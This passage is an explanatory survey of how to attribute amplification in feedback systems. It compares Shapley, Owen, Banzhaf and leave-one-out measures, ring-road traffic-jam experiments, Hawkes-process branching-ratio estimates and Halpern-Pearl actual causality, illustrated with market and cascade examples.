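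Kwon, Lee and Pouliot (2024), in *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model*, proposed the same approach for economic models, with groups of parameters in place of groups of agents. Economists often switch on one factor at a time and report the share of the outcome it produces alone. In an earlier study of how badly China and the United States allocate capital, the shares for five factors added up to 0.96 for China and only 0.46 for the United States. Group Shapley values always add up to 1, and they satisfy the four axioms when these are applied to groups instead of individuals.

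The result depends on how the researcher groups agents into classes. In the two-agent market, A and B both have positive gains, so both are trend followers. If they form one class, that class gets the whole 4.26. If the researcher separates fast trend followers from slow ones, A and B might fall into different classes and get 2.20 and 2.06.

The Owen value goes one step further and divides each class's share among its members. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes it as a two-step calculation, first among the groups and then within each group. This gives the same result as the restricted joining orders described earlier. For agent i in a group of s members, with m groups in all, the formula is

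Owen(i) = Σ Σ [ r! × (m − r − 1)! / m! ] × [ t! × (s − t − 1)! / s! ] × [ v(Q and T with i) − v(Q and T) ].

Here Q contains all the members of r other groups, and T contains t members of i's own group. The two sums run over every possible Q and T. As *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains, each of the other groups joins as a whole, while the members of i's own group join one at a time. The first two brackets are therefore ordinary Shapley weights, one for the groups and one for the members.

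The Owen value requires fewer coalitions because it keeps the other groups whole. For 20 agents in four classes of five, it needs at most 1,024 coalitions instead of about a million. Each class requires 256, since each of the 8 combinations of the other three classes is paired with each of the 32 combinations of its own members. The Owen value also leaves out markets that a researcher may consider irrelevant, such as one with half of the trend followers and half of the market makers.

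### One trader with two accounts

Suppose A divides its trading equally between two accounts, each with a gain of 0.25. The accounts follow the same rule as before, so the market is unchanged, with a loop gain of 0.9 and a variance of 5.26. But a researcher who treats each account as an agent now has three players.

B is equally likely to join first, second or third. It adds 0.19 if it joins first, 0.66 if after one of A's accounts and 3.93 if after both. B's share is the average of these, 1.60, down from 2.06. A's accounts get the rest of the 4.26, so their combined share rises from 2.20 to 2.67.

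This happens because most of the amplification appears when the last agent joins. B joined last in half of the orders when there were two players, but with three it joins last in only a third, and one of A's accounts joins last in the rest. If A kept splitting its trading into smaller accounts, its combined share would approach 3.26 and B's would approach 1.00.

This matters for strategy classes because some contain many small traders and others a few large ones. If A were a crowd of 400 small trend followers and B a single firm, adding up individual Shapley values would attribute about 77% of the amplification to the crowd, while treating the crowd as one player would attribute 52% to it. Similarly, the sum of an agent's scores over all its actions generally differs from the share it would get as a single player, and this sum can change if the simulation uses shorter time steps.

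Economists have studied this problem as a form of manipulation. *Merging and Splitting in Cooperative Games* (2012) collects results on which rules players can exploit by combining or dividing themselves. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020) proves that a player never loses by copying itself under the Shapley value if returns diminish as players join and the copy adds nothing new. The proof doesn't apply to the feedback model, which has increasing returns, but the combined share rises there too. When the shares are charges for volatility, a higher share is bad for A, so A would have a reason to merge its accounts.

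Two alternatives keep A's share at 2.20. One is the Owen value with A's accounts as a group. The other is the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight instead of giving every order the same weight. The sums below can differ by 0.01 because of rounding:

| Method | A's total | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, A as one player | 2.20 | 2.06 | 4.26 |
| Shapley, two separate accounts | 2.67 | 1.60 | 4.26 |
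| Owen, two accounts in one group | 2.20 | 2.06 | 4.26 |
| Banzhaf, two separate accounts | 2.20 | 1.36 | 3.57 |

With the Banzhaf value, splitting into two accounts doesn't change A's total, but it does change B's, and the shares no longer add up to the amplification. The Owen value has neither problem, but the researcher has to know that the two accounts belong to the same agent. That is easy in a simulation, where the researcher wrote the agents' rules, and harder in a real market, where one firm can trade under several names. B's leave-one-out effect doesn't require this knowledge. It is 3.93 however many accounts A uses, because removing B always leaves the same market.

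## The view that amplification belongs to the whole system

A trader's Shapley share of a crash can grow just because the trader opens a second account, which shouldn't happen. On the whole-system view, this defect arises because no trader has a separate quantity of amplification to measure. The agents produce runaway feedback together, so a list of shares misdescribes it however carefully the researcher calculates them.

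In the simple feedback model, whether disturbances die out depends only on the loop gain, which is the sum of all the agents' gains. Suppose three trend followers have gains of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.3. The loop gain is 1.25, so disturbances grow without limit. Any two of the gains add up to less than 1, so removing any one trend follower makes the market stable. With all three present, the variance is infinite and can't be divided among them. If the outcome is instead 1 for a runaway market and 0 for a stable one, Shapley attribution gives each trend follower a third, even though one has twice the gain of another, because the market runs away only when all three are present.

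An agent's effect also depends on its company. Here a trend follower with a gain of 0.3 joins four different markets:

| Combined gain of the other traders | Variance without the trend follower | Variance with the trend follower |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 5.26 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | grows without limit |

In the market at the top of the table, the other traders overcorrect, so a price that is too high is soon too low. The trend follower offsets some of this overcorrection and calms the market. In the market at the bottom, the same trader following the same rule sets off runaway feedback. A researcher who knew only about the trend follower couldn't predict which effect it would have.

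In *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, Novotny (2026) found a similar dependence in a much richer simulation. Thirty traders hold an asset bought with borrowed money and have to sell if its price falls too far. Other traders post standing offers to buy and sell, and Novotny varied how closely these offers track the asset's fundamental value rather than its current price. Some orders come from herders, who trade in the direction of recent price changes. There is no outside shock. Novotny measured how often one side of the market had no standing offers, with and without the borrowing. The thirty traders never trade without borrowed money, so the difference between the two measurements is their leave-one-out effect as a class.

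When the offers stayed near fundamental value, the borrowers had no effect, and none was forced to sell. When the offers mostly followed the price and 30% of orders came from herders, the borrowers raised the fraction of time that one side was empty by 0.36. Without herders, the borrowers again had no effect. With 50% herders, the borrowers' effect was usually slightly negative, in a market that the herders alone had already emptied.

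### A market as an ecology

Economists who compare trading strategies with biological species have developed this view furthest. Farmer's *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, which goes back to 1994, treats the money invested in a strategy as the population of a species. It assumes that the logarithm of the price moves in proportion to the traders' combined orders, so each order has a separate effect on the price. Apart from dividends and outside noise, each strategy's profit is therefore the sum of the separate effects of the other strategies. If traders reinvest their profits, their capital follows the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for populations that compete or prey on one another.

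Farmer's division of profits works because the price rule makes the effects of orders additive. Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, replaced that rule with one that sets the price where total demand equals a fixed supply of the stock. They found that, under the new rule, the relations between strategies depend so strongly on the mix of strategies that the simple Lotka–Volterra equations are a poor approximation.

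Their market has value investors, trend followers and noise traders, with one fund for each strategy. The value investors estimate the stock's value from its past dividends and buy when the price is below it. The noise traders also slightly prefer to buy when the stock is cheap. To study one mix at a time, Scholl and colleagues switched off profit reinvestment and reset each fund's wealth at every step. They then varied the three funds' shares of wealth while keeping the total the same, and averaged over many long runs.

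With the noise traders at 42% of total wealth, the volatility of both other strategies' returns rose steadily as the trend followers' share increased. But the trend followers and value investors split the remaining 58%, so the value investors, who pull the price back towards the asset's value, lost share at the same rate. Whenever total wealth is fixed, shrinking one class enlarges at least one of the others. The comparison therefore measures the effect of shifting wealth between classes, and can't show how much of the added volatility came from having more trend followers and how much from having fewer value investors.

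The size of the effect also depends on the starting mix of investors. Price volatility was low and nearly constant across most mixes, but much higher past a sharp boundary, where there were few value investors. Moving a little wealth away from the trend followers makes a large difference close to this boundary and almost none far from it.

Scholl and colleagues then let the funds reinvest their profits and followed one market for 200 simulated years. In a regression, the wealth of the three strategies accounted for 79% of the variation in daily volatility. The coefficient was 107 for trend followers, −68 for value investors and 2.4 for noise traders. According to these figures, moving wealth from trend followers to value investors lowers volatility two-thirds more than moving the same amount to noise traders. So the effect of having fewer trend followers on volatility depends on which strategy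 the researcher gives their money to.

Removing the trend followers might also affect the market indirectly. Their wealth and that of the value investors tended to rise and fall together, so a market that lost its trend followers might in time lose some of its value investors too. For this reason, Scholl and colleagues conclude that the trend followers' net effect on market malfunctions is "not obvious", even though the regression links them to instability.

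They describe the relations between strategies with a community matrix, a table that ecologists use to show how each species affects the growth of the others. In the market version, each entry is the change in one strategy's average return per unit increase in another's share of wealth:

| Effect of more wealth in one strategy on another's return | Balanced market | Market with 55% value investors |
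|---|---|---|
| Trend followers on value investors | +22.4% | −1.9% |
| Value investors on trend followers | +15.2% | +6.9% |
| Noise traders on value investors | +26.6% | +8.9% |
| Noise traders on trend followers | +11.1% | +6.8% |

In the balanced market, where all three strategies earn the same return, trend followers and value investors benefit from each other. In the market dominated by value investors, trend followers gain at value investors' expense, a predator-prey relation. These entries measure returns, not volatility, so they are only indirect evidence about amplification. But they show that trend followers can harm value investors in one market and not in another, even though both markets have the same kinds of trader following the same rules.

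Scholl and colleagues also used a removal test. To find out which strategies profit from which, they set one strategy's wealth to zero, left the other two unchanged and recorded how the others' returns fell. In the balanced market, this gives a simple food chain with noise traders at the bottom, value investors in the middle and trend followers at the top. In a market with 80% trend followers, the chain becomes a circle. Value investors profit from noise traders, trend followers from value investors, and noise traders from the volatility that trend followers create. No single strategy is therefore the ultimate source of the others' profits.

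### Traffic jams without a bad driver

Experiments with real cars provide some of the clearest evidence for the whole-system view. Yuki Sugiyama of Nagoya University and colleagues asked the drivers of 22 cars to keep to a steady 30 km/h on a circular track 230 metres around. According to an Institute of Physics press release, *An accident?* (2008), traffic flowed freely at first, but small changes of speed grew as they passed from car to car, until some cars briefly came to a standstill. No junction, narrow stretch or accident started the jam.

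Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues repeated the experiment indoors on a 314-metre circle (*Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, 2013). They used cars of one model and varied the number between 10 and 40, with students taking turns driving. Traffic flowed freely with 25 or fewer cars, and jams formed with 28 or more. Removing three of 28 cars would therefore probably prevent the jam, no matter which three were removed.

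These results come mostly from the second of two days. On the first day, speeds did not become more uneven as cars were added, even with 40 on the track. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to extremely cautious driving and left most of that day's sessions out of their analysis. So the number of cars alone was not enough to cause a jam. Drivers also had to be trying to keep up their speed, although no driver had to be worse than the rest.

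In the market model the agents' gains add up, but on a ring road they multiply, because each driver reacts mainly to the car in front. As a rough illustration, suppose each of 22 drivers changes speed by 5% more than the car ahead. A disturbance then grows to 2.9 times its original size in one trip around the ring. If one driver instead changes speed by only 30% as much as the car ahead, the disturbance comes back at 84% of its original size and gradually dies out, even though the other 21 drive as before.

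Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, showed that one car really can do this. They used 21 cars on a 260-metre ring and told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap that opened. A wave of stopping and starting appeared after 79 seconds. At 126 seconds, a computer took over the speed of one car and held it at a set value unless the car ahead was too close. Stern and colleagues then tried several speeds:

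| Control of the one car | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Hard braking events per car per km |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving, with a wave | 3.31 | 8.58 |
| Computer, 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 3.45 |
| Computer, 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Computer, 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Computer, 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 2.50 |
| Computer, 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary driving again | 1.44 | 2.95 |

At 7.5 m/s, the car matched the average speed of the traffic, and the spread of speeds was 81% lower than during the wave. The number of cars passing per hour was also 14% higher. At 8 m/s, the car kept catching up with the one ahead, and the wave returned.

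This was a single run, but the wave faded and returned as the researchers changed the control, so coincidence is unlikely. In another run, a trained human driver halved the spread by trying to hold a steady speed, and the spread rose again when the driver went back to closing gaps. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect on a real motorway near Nashville, where one car in one of four lanes made the speeds of the vehicles around it more even.

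### The difference between a lever and a cause

Stern and colleagues' experiment resembles a leave-one-out test in which a computer replaces one driver. By that test, the driver's effect would be the 81% reduction in the spread of speeds. But before the computer took over, this car moved like the others, so it is hard to see why its driver should be responsible for 81% of the wave. If a computer in any other car would have worked equally well, each of the 21 drivers would have the same effect, and their effects would add up to about 17 times the wave that occurred.

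The controlled car was a lever, meaning an agent through which someone can stop the amplification. But its driver was no more the cause of the wave than any of the other 20 drivers, because the wave came from the number of cars and the way all the drivers closed gaps.

A lever need not have been present when the amplification occurred. In the two-agent market, adding a trader with a gain of −0.9 would bring the loop gain to zero and reduce the variance from 5.26 to 1, but this trader played no part in the earlier volatility. Conversely, an agent can take part in runaway feedback without being a useful lever. If six trend followers each have a gain of 0.3, the loop gain is 1.8. Removing any one of them lowers it only to 1.5, so the market is still unstable.

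A removal test identifies agents whose removal changes the amplification. Blaming one of those agents requires a further argument, for example that it broke a rule or behaved differently from others in its position.

### Measuring the loop instead of the agents

Researchers who accept the whole-system view can measure the strength of the feedback without attributing it to any particular agent. This is fairly easy in a simulation. The researcher starts two identical runs with the same random events, adds a small disturbance to one, and measures how much of the difference remains at the next step. In the simple feedback model, the remaining fraction is the loop gain.

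Real markets don't allow this experiment, so economists and physicists estimate the feedback from records of price changes. They usually use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with its aftershocks. The rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ),

where μ is the rate of events that come from outside, the tᵢ are the times of past events, and φ describes how strongly an event's influence persists. The branching ratio n is the total area under φ, which is the average number of events that one event directly triggers. Those events trigger others in turn, so each outside event leads to n + n² + n³ + … = n/(1 − n) further events. The fraction of all events that other events have triggered is then n itself. A ratio of 1 has much the same significance as a loop gain of 1.

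In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette applied the model to futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The estimated share of self-generated price changes rose from about 30% in 1998 to over 70% from 2007, as automated trading spread. In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) analysed the same kind of futures and found a share close to 100% in every year from 1998 to 2011. The gap between these estimates is large because each outside event leads to 3 others on average when the share is 75%, but to 99 when it is 99%.

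The disagreement is mainly about slow feedback. Filimonov and Sornette fitted the model to periods of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that an event's influence fades exponentially, so they could not detect reactions that take hours or days. Hardiman and colleagues used two-month periods and let the influence fade much more slowly. They also generated artificial data in which the ratio was always 1 and only the speed of the fastest reactions increased over the years. Filimonov and Sornette's method, applied to these data, gave ratios below 1 that rose over time, much like the original result.

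In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied by generating artificial data with no feedback. The events occurred independently, but at a rate that changed between periods. The fitted ratio was still close to 1, because the model treated the clustering of events in busy periods as the result of events triggering one another. So each side showed that a market matching its own view could still produce the other side's result.

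*Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (Hardiman and Bouchaud, 2014) proposes a simpler estimate that needs no assumption about how the influence fades. The researcher counts the events in many long periods of equal length and calculates 1 − √(mean/variance). Independent events at a steady rate have a variance equal to their mean, which gives a ratio of 0. But a changing outside rate also increases the variance, so the method doesn't settle the dispute. Hardiman and Bouchaud warn that a ratio of 1 can be taken literally only if markets follow the Hawkes model exactly.

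More data would help less than one might expect. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, proved that slow feedback and outside events look nearly the same in any finite record. If influence fades at the rate that Hardiman and colleagues found for long delays, Herrera-Marín's formula implies that halving the worst-case error takes about 19 times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary statistical estimate.

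The data can also create apparent feedback. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, studied eight heavily traded US stocks using a combined feed of quotes from more than a dozen exchanges. In most of these stocks, about half of the recorded changes lasted less than a millisecond, often because one exchange's new quote arrived before another's. A single price move then appears as two, and the model counts the second as a reaction to the first. The raw data gave about three times as much triggering within one second as the cleaned data. Lee recommends reporting the triggering within a fixed time, such as one or ten seconds, because the data determine it much better than they determine total triggering.

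This is a sensible compromise, though it leaves out the slow feedback that the original dispute was about. A low estimate doesn't guarantee stability either. In Novotny's simulation, a rough version of the branching ratio never exceeded 0.45, even in crises that began without an outside shock, and it fell towards zero in the deepest ones.

When there are several types of event, a matrix of branching ratios shows how many events of each type one event triggers, and the matrix's largest eigenvalue replaces n. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) estimates this eigenvalue for orders in two linked types of electricity contract. It was 0.952 in normal conditions and 0.956 under stress, while the rate of outside orders was higher under stress. This suggests that stressed markets were busier because more outside orders arrived, not because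 traders reacted more strongly to one another. A removal test would not have shown this, because it compares agents rather than conditions.

### Choosing what to change

Even if amplification belongs to the whole system, designers and regulators can change only particular agents or rules, so they still need to know which change helps. A regulator can tell from a loop gain of 1.25 that a market is unstable, but not whose trading to restrain. In the market where the three traders have gains of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.3, halving the largest gain lowers the total from 1.25 to 0.95, which makes the market stable. Halving either of the others leaves the total above 1, so the market stays unstable.

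Sometimes the best intervention is a rule that applies to everyone. In Novotny's market, the severity of a crisis depended mainly on how far the price could fall before a borrower had to sell. That limit depends on both the amount borrowed and the minimum stake that lenders require borrowers to keep. Borrowers with assets worth 8 times their own money and a 10% minimum stake could withstand a fall of 2.8%. Those with assets worth 10 times their own money and a 7.5% minimum could withstand 2.7%. In both cases, one side of the market was empty 39% of the time. A regulator could use this result to change the borrowing rules without deciding which borrower was to blame.

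A researcher can also combine the two approaches by using the loop gain as the outcome measure in a removal test. Removing each of the three trend followers in turn lowers the gain by 0.6, 0.35 and 0.3, which add up to 1.25. The gain can therefore be divided among the traders even though the variance can't. But this works only because the gains in that model add. On the ring road they multiply, so a single driver who passed on none of the disturbance would reduce the loop gain to zero.

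## When agents' effects depend on one another

If each agent had the same effect on the outcome whoever else was present, the three views would agree. An agent's leave-one-out effect would equal its Shapley value, and the effects would add up to the total. The views part because of interaction effects, the parts of an outcome that appear only when certain agents are present together. For A and B in the two-agent market, the interaction effect is

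v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = 5.26 − 1.33 − 1.19 + 1.00 = 3.74,

out of a total amplification of 4.26. This is the joint part that leave-one-out removal counts twice and Shapley attribution splits equally, while on the whole-system view it belongs to the pair. The equal split is a convention that no measurement of the market could confirm or refute.

The same accounting works for any number of agents. A researcher can write any outcome as v(∅) plus an amount λ(T) for each group of agents T, where λ(T) is the part that needs every member of T to be present. Then

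LOO(i) = Σ λ(T) and φ(i) = Σ λ(T) / |T|,

where both sums run over all the groups that contain agent i. Leave-one-out removal credits every member of a group with the whole joint amount, while Shapley attribution gives each member an equal share.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), a paper on explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, argues that Shapley values are of limited use when the effects of a model's inputs don't add. In one of its examples, each of a model's d inputs gets 1/d of the prediction, whatever the input's value. Equal shares also hid the differences between the trend followers with gains of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.3, which each got a third of the runaway.

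### Too many causes

Joint amounts can also be negative, because agents can duplicate one another's effects. Suppose a market contains only trend followers, each with a gain of 0.4, and the outcome is 1 if the market runs away and 0 if it is stable. With three trend followers, the loop gain is 1.2. Removing any one lowers it to 0.8 and stops the runaway, so each is a but-for cause with a leave-one-out effect of 1.

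With four trend followers, the loop gain is 1.6. Removing any one still leaves 1.2, so the runaway still happens and every leave-one-out effect is now zero. The extra trend follower makes the market less stable but also makes each trend follower look harmless. The zeros are correct as forecasts of what would happen if one of the four were suspended, but they are not evidence that the four played no part in the runaway. The Shapley value attributes a quarter of the runaway to each, because it starts when the third one joins and each is equally likely to be third.

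Lawyers call this overdetermined causation. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, quote the legal scholar Richard Wright's definition, which covers two kinds of case, and illustrate both with a village that drinks from a polluted lake. A speaker factory and a medicine factory each produce enough waste to make the water untreatable. If both discharge at once, they duplicate each other's effect, and both are causes. If the speaker factory discharges a few hours earlier, it preempts the medicine factory and is the only cause.

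In both cases, leave-one-out removal gives each factory zero and Shapley attribution gives each half. Neither method can distinguish the two cases, because v depends only on which factories operate and whether the village ends up without water.

### A cascade of 100 people

Interactions can involve far more than two agents. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a riot among 100 people, numbered here from 0 to 99, in which person i joins once i others have joined. Person 0 joins unprompted, person 1 follows, and eventually all 100 join. Without person i, people 0 to i − 1 still join, but person i + 1 needs i + 1 others and only i have joined, so no one else joins. The leave-one-out effect of person i is therefore 100 − i, and the effects add up to 5,050 for a cascade of 100 people.

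For the Shapley values, consider the k-th person to join. That person joins only if all of the first k people are present, counting the k-th. This adds 1 to the cascade, and each of the k people gets 1/k of it. Person i is among the first k people for every k from i + 1 to 100, so

φ(i) = 1/(i + 1) + 1/(i + 2) + … + 1/100.

| Person | Cascade without this person | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
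|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 5.19 |
| 9 | 9 | 91 | 2.36 |
| 49 | 49 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 | 0.01 |

The Shapley values of all 100 people add up to 100. Both methods rank the people in the same order, but person 0's Shapley value of 5.19 does not show that stopping person 0 prevents the entire riot.

Adding a second person who needs no prompting increases the cascade to 101. Removing any one person then lowers it by exactly 1, because the riot always has one more member than the next recruit needs. The leave-one-out effects therefore add up to 101, the size of the cascade, as they would if nobody had influenced anybody. Yet removing persons 3 and 10 together stops the cascade at 10.

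### Removing pairs

To detect such dependence, a researcher can remove agents two at a time and calculate

v(N) − v(N without i) − v(N without j) + v(N without i and j).

The result is positive when two agents reinforce each other, as A and B do, and negative when one can substitute for the other. It is 101 − 100 − 100 + 10 = −89 for persons 3 and 10, and −1 for any two of the four trend followers.

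With 20 agents there are 190 pairs, so a researcher who tests them all needs 211 settings, about ten times as many as for leave-one-out removal. With 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs. Testing pairs may not be enough either. If the market has five trend followers with gains of 0.4, removing any two still leaves a loop gain of 1.2, so the researcher would have to test groups of three.

The interaction between two agents also depends on who else is present. The ten identical agents with gains of 0.09 show how much. In an otherwise empty market, the interaction between two of them is 0.02. In the full market it is 1.52, almost ninety times as much. The Shapley interaction index averages over all the possibilities:

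I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S) ],

where S runs over every coalition that contains neither agent. The weights give every coalition size the same influence on the average. For two of the ten agents, the index is 0.26.

An average like this can be badly misleading because opposite interactions cancel. Among the four trend followers with gains of 0.4, the interaction between any two is 0 when neither of the other two is present, 1 when one is, and −1 when both are. The index is zero, even though the runaway depends on how many of the four are present. Someone deciding which agents to remove from the actual market should look at the interaction in that market instead of the average.

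The calculations are much easier if no group of more than two agents has an interaction effect of its own. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) defines an outcome function as k-additive if the interaction index is zero for every group of more than k players. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) uses this idea to estimate Shapley values from a subset of the coalitions. With 20 agents and k = 2, the function has only 211 unknowns: one for the empty market, 20 for single agents and 190 for pairs.

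*ESENSC* (2026) proves that when no interaction goes beyond pairs, a rule that takes far less computation gives exactly the Shapley values. In that case, the formulas above show that an agent's Shapley value includes half of each of its pair amounts, while its leave-one-out effect includes all of each and its effect when alone includes none. The Shapley value is therefore the average of those two effects. For A, this is (0.33 + 4.07)/2 = 2.20.

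This shortcut works poorly when there is feedback. Among the ten identical agents, single agents and pairs account for only about a fifth of the amplification, and the rest requires three or more agents together. Averaging the two effects would give each agent 1.18, or 11.8 in total, but the amplification to be divided among them is only 4.26.

### Influence that overlaps

Chen and Teng (2016), in *Interplay between Social Influence and Network Centrality*, compared Shapley values in social networks with single-node influence, a single-agent score that takes little compute. Single-node influence is the average number of people a cascade reaches when one person starts it alone. It is the opposite extreme from leave-one-out removal, which takes one agent out of the full set. In their experiments, each newly reached person has one chance to reach each neighbour, with a given probability. The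 coalition is the set of people who start the cascade. Everyone else stays in the network and can pass it on, so the comparison does not measure the effect of removing people.

Chen and Teng calculate single-node influence and the Shapley value in almost the same way. They pick a person at random and trace back everyone who could have reached that person in one simulated run. Each of these people gets a full credit toward single-node influence, but only an equal share of one credit toward the Shapley value. The two scores therefore differ most when many people could have reached the same person.

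One of their examples has two separate connected groups, one of ten people and one of three, and influence always succeeds within each group. Single-node influence is 10 for each member of the larger group and 3 for each member of the smaller one. The Shapley value is 1 for everyone, because a member of the larger group reaches more people but nine others could reach the same people. If everyone started active and the researcher made one person start inactive instead, the others would still reach that person, so every leave-one-out effect would be zero.

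If influence is equally strong in both directions along every link in a network, everyone's Shapley value is 1, no matter how many links they have. Chen and Teng consider such networks unrealistic, but a score that is the same for the centre of a star network and its tips is a poor guide to who can start a large cascade.

Single-node influence misses threshold effects. Suppose three people can persuade a fourth, but only if all three are active from the start. Nobody can persuade anyone else alone, so all four people score 1. The Shapley value gives the three persuaders 1.08 each and the fourth person 0.75. A researcher who tested the three trend followers with gains of 0.4 one at a time would likewise miss their combined effect, since none of them can cause a runaway alone.

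On real networks the two scores often agree. In a network of 679 data-mining researchers, the top-ten lists shared between seven and ten names, depending on how Chen and Teng set the probabilities of influence. But the scores disagreed in one version of a network of 654,628 computer scientists. The researcher with the highest single-node influence could reach about 95,000 people but ranked below 2,100th by Shapley value. The researcher with the highest Shapley value could reach 77,000 but ranked only about 68,000th by single-node influence.

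This happens because the authors' audiences overlap. Each of the 50 most influential authors could reach at least 94,200 people alone, but the best set of 50 starting authors reached only about 95,900 together. Adding the 50 individual scores would give more than seven times the number of people in the network.

Shapley values took nearly seven days to compute on this network, compared with 28 seconds for single-node influence. But they can be more useful for choosing a group. On a network of users of the film-rating site Flixster, the 50 people with the highest Shapley values reached 8.3% more people on average than the 50 with the highest single-node influence.

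### Redundant members of a team

Lu and colleagues found the same problem in their office-work teams of language-model agents. Each team had three specialists, in scheduling, project management and analytics, and two identical generalists for customer records and email. Removing one generalist has little effect because the other can do the same work. Shapley attribution still gives both of them credit, because each is useful in a smaller team that lacks the other.

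Leave-one-out effects were close to zero for most agents. Their rank correlation with Shapley values was 0.50 when the agents worked independently and 0.10 when they shared findings. It was 0.90 when they reported to a coordinator, probably because both methods ranked the coordinator first. In teams built on a DeepSeek model, the correlation was again low without a coordinator, at 0.36 and 0.10.

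Redundancy probably doesn't explain all of this. Two identical generalists can explain two scores near zero, but not near-zero scores across most of a team of five. Small random errors can also change the order of scores that are near zero. When Lu and colleagues repeated the same removals in their crafting game, the two sets of results had a rank correlation of only 0.76 to 0.86. The top of the ranking is more stable. In further tests with other models, leave-one-out removal and Shapley attribution agreed on the most important agent in 39 of 47 settings.

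### Actual causes

Philosophers and computer scientists approach overdetermination differently. They ask whether one event was an actual cause of another, a yes-or-no question that doesn't require dividing the effect among its causes. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl extended the but-for test to answer it. Under their original 2001 definition, a factor can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to the other factors, called a contingency. Further conditions rule out spurious causes. For each of the four trend followers, the contingency is that one of the others is absent. The market then runs away only if all three remaining trend followers are present, so each of the four is a cause.

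*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows fewer contingencies. A test of causation may hold other factors at their actual values, but may not change them. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone is enough to burn it down. Each is a cause under the original definition, but only part of a cause under the modified one, where the cause is the lightning and the match together. Similarly, under the modified definition, each of the six pairs among the four trend followers is a cause. This helps a regulator, because the pairs are also the smallest groups whose removal stops the runaway.

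The definition can also separate a cause from a backup, which v cannot do. In the polluted lake, the speaker factory's waste crossed the threshold first. A researcher can hold fixed the fact that the medicine factory's waste did not cross it, and then remove the speaker factory. The water stays drinkable, so the speaker factory is a cause. The same procedure doesn't make the medicine factory a cause. Halpern uses this procedure for a case in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first. The procedure requires a record of how the outcome came about, which a simulation can supply.

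Halpern limits the definition to models without feedback, in which no event influences its own causes. A simulation, even of a runaway market, satisfies this condition if the researcher treats each action and price at each time step as a separate event. Today's price can then affect tomorrow's trades but not today's.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish an agent that was decisive from one among many. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore define a degree of responsibility, 1/(m + 1), where m is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before one more becomes decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. For trend followers with gains of 0.4, the measures compare as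 follows:

| Trend followers | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each | Responsibility of each | Removals needed to stop the runaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 3 |

Degrees of responsibility don't add up to 1, so they can't be used to split a bill among the agents. In this market, though, a trend follower's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the number of trend followers a regulator would have to suspend, so the regulator can work out that number from it.

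### Agents who react to one another

These definitions give odd results when agents watch one another and respond. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies models in which several agents act over many steps and each sees only part of the situation. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. The modified definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

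The but-for test gives an absurd result in a different example, in which an assassin has two chances to poison the victim's water. The assassin uses the first and would have used the second if the water had still been clean. Preventing the death therefore requires changing what happens on both occasions, so the but-for cause is the first poisoning together with the decision not to poison on the second occasion. The same problem arises with a trader who sells everything today and would otherwise have sold tomorrow.

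Triantafyllou and colleagues solve both problems by taking account of what each agent knew. They start with a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information at that moment in the altered run. Otherwise, it is only part of the contingency. By this test, the first poisoning is the cause of death in the two-chance example, and the bodyguard's choice is not a cause in the other.

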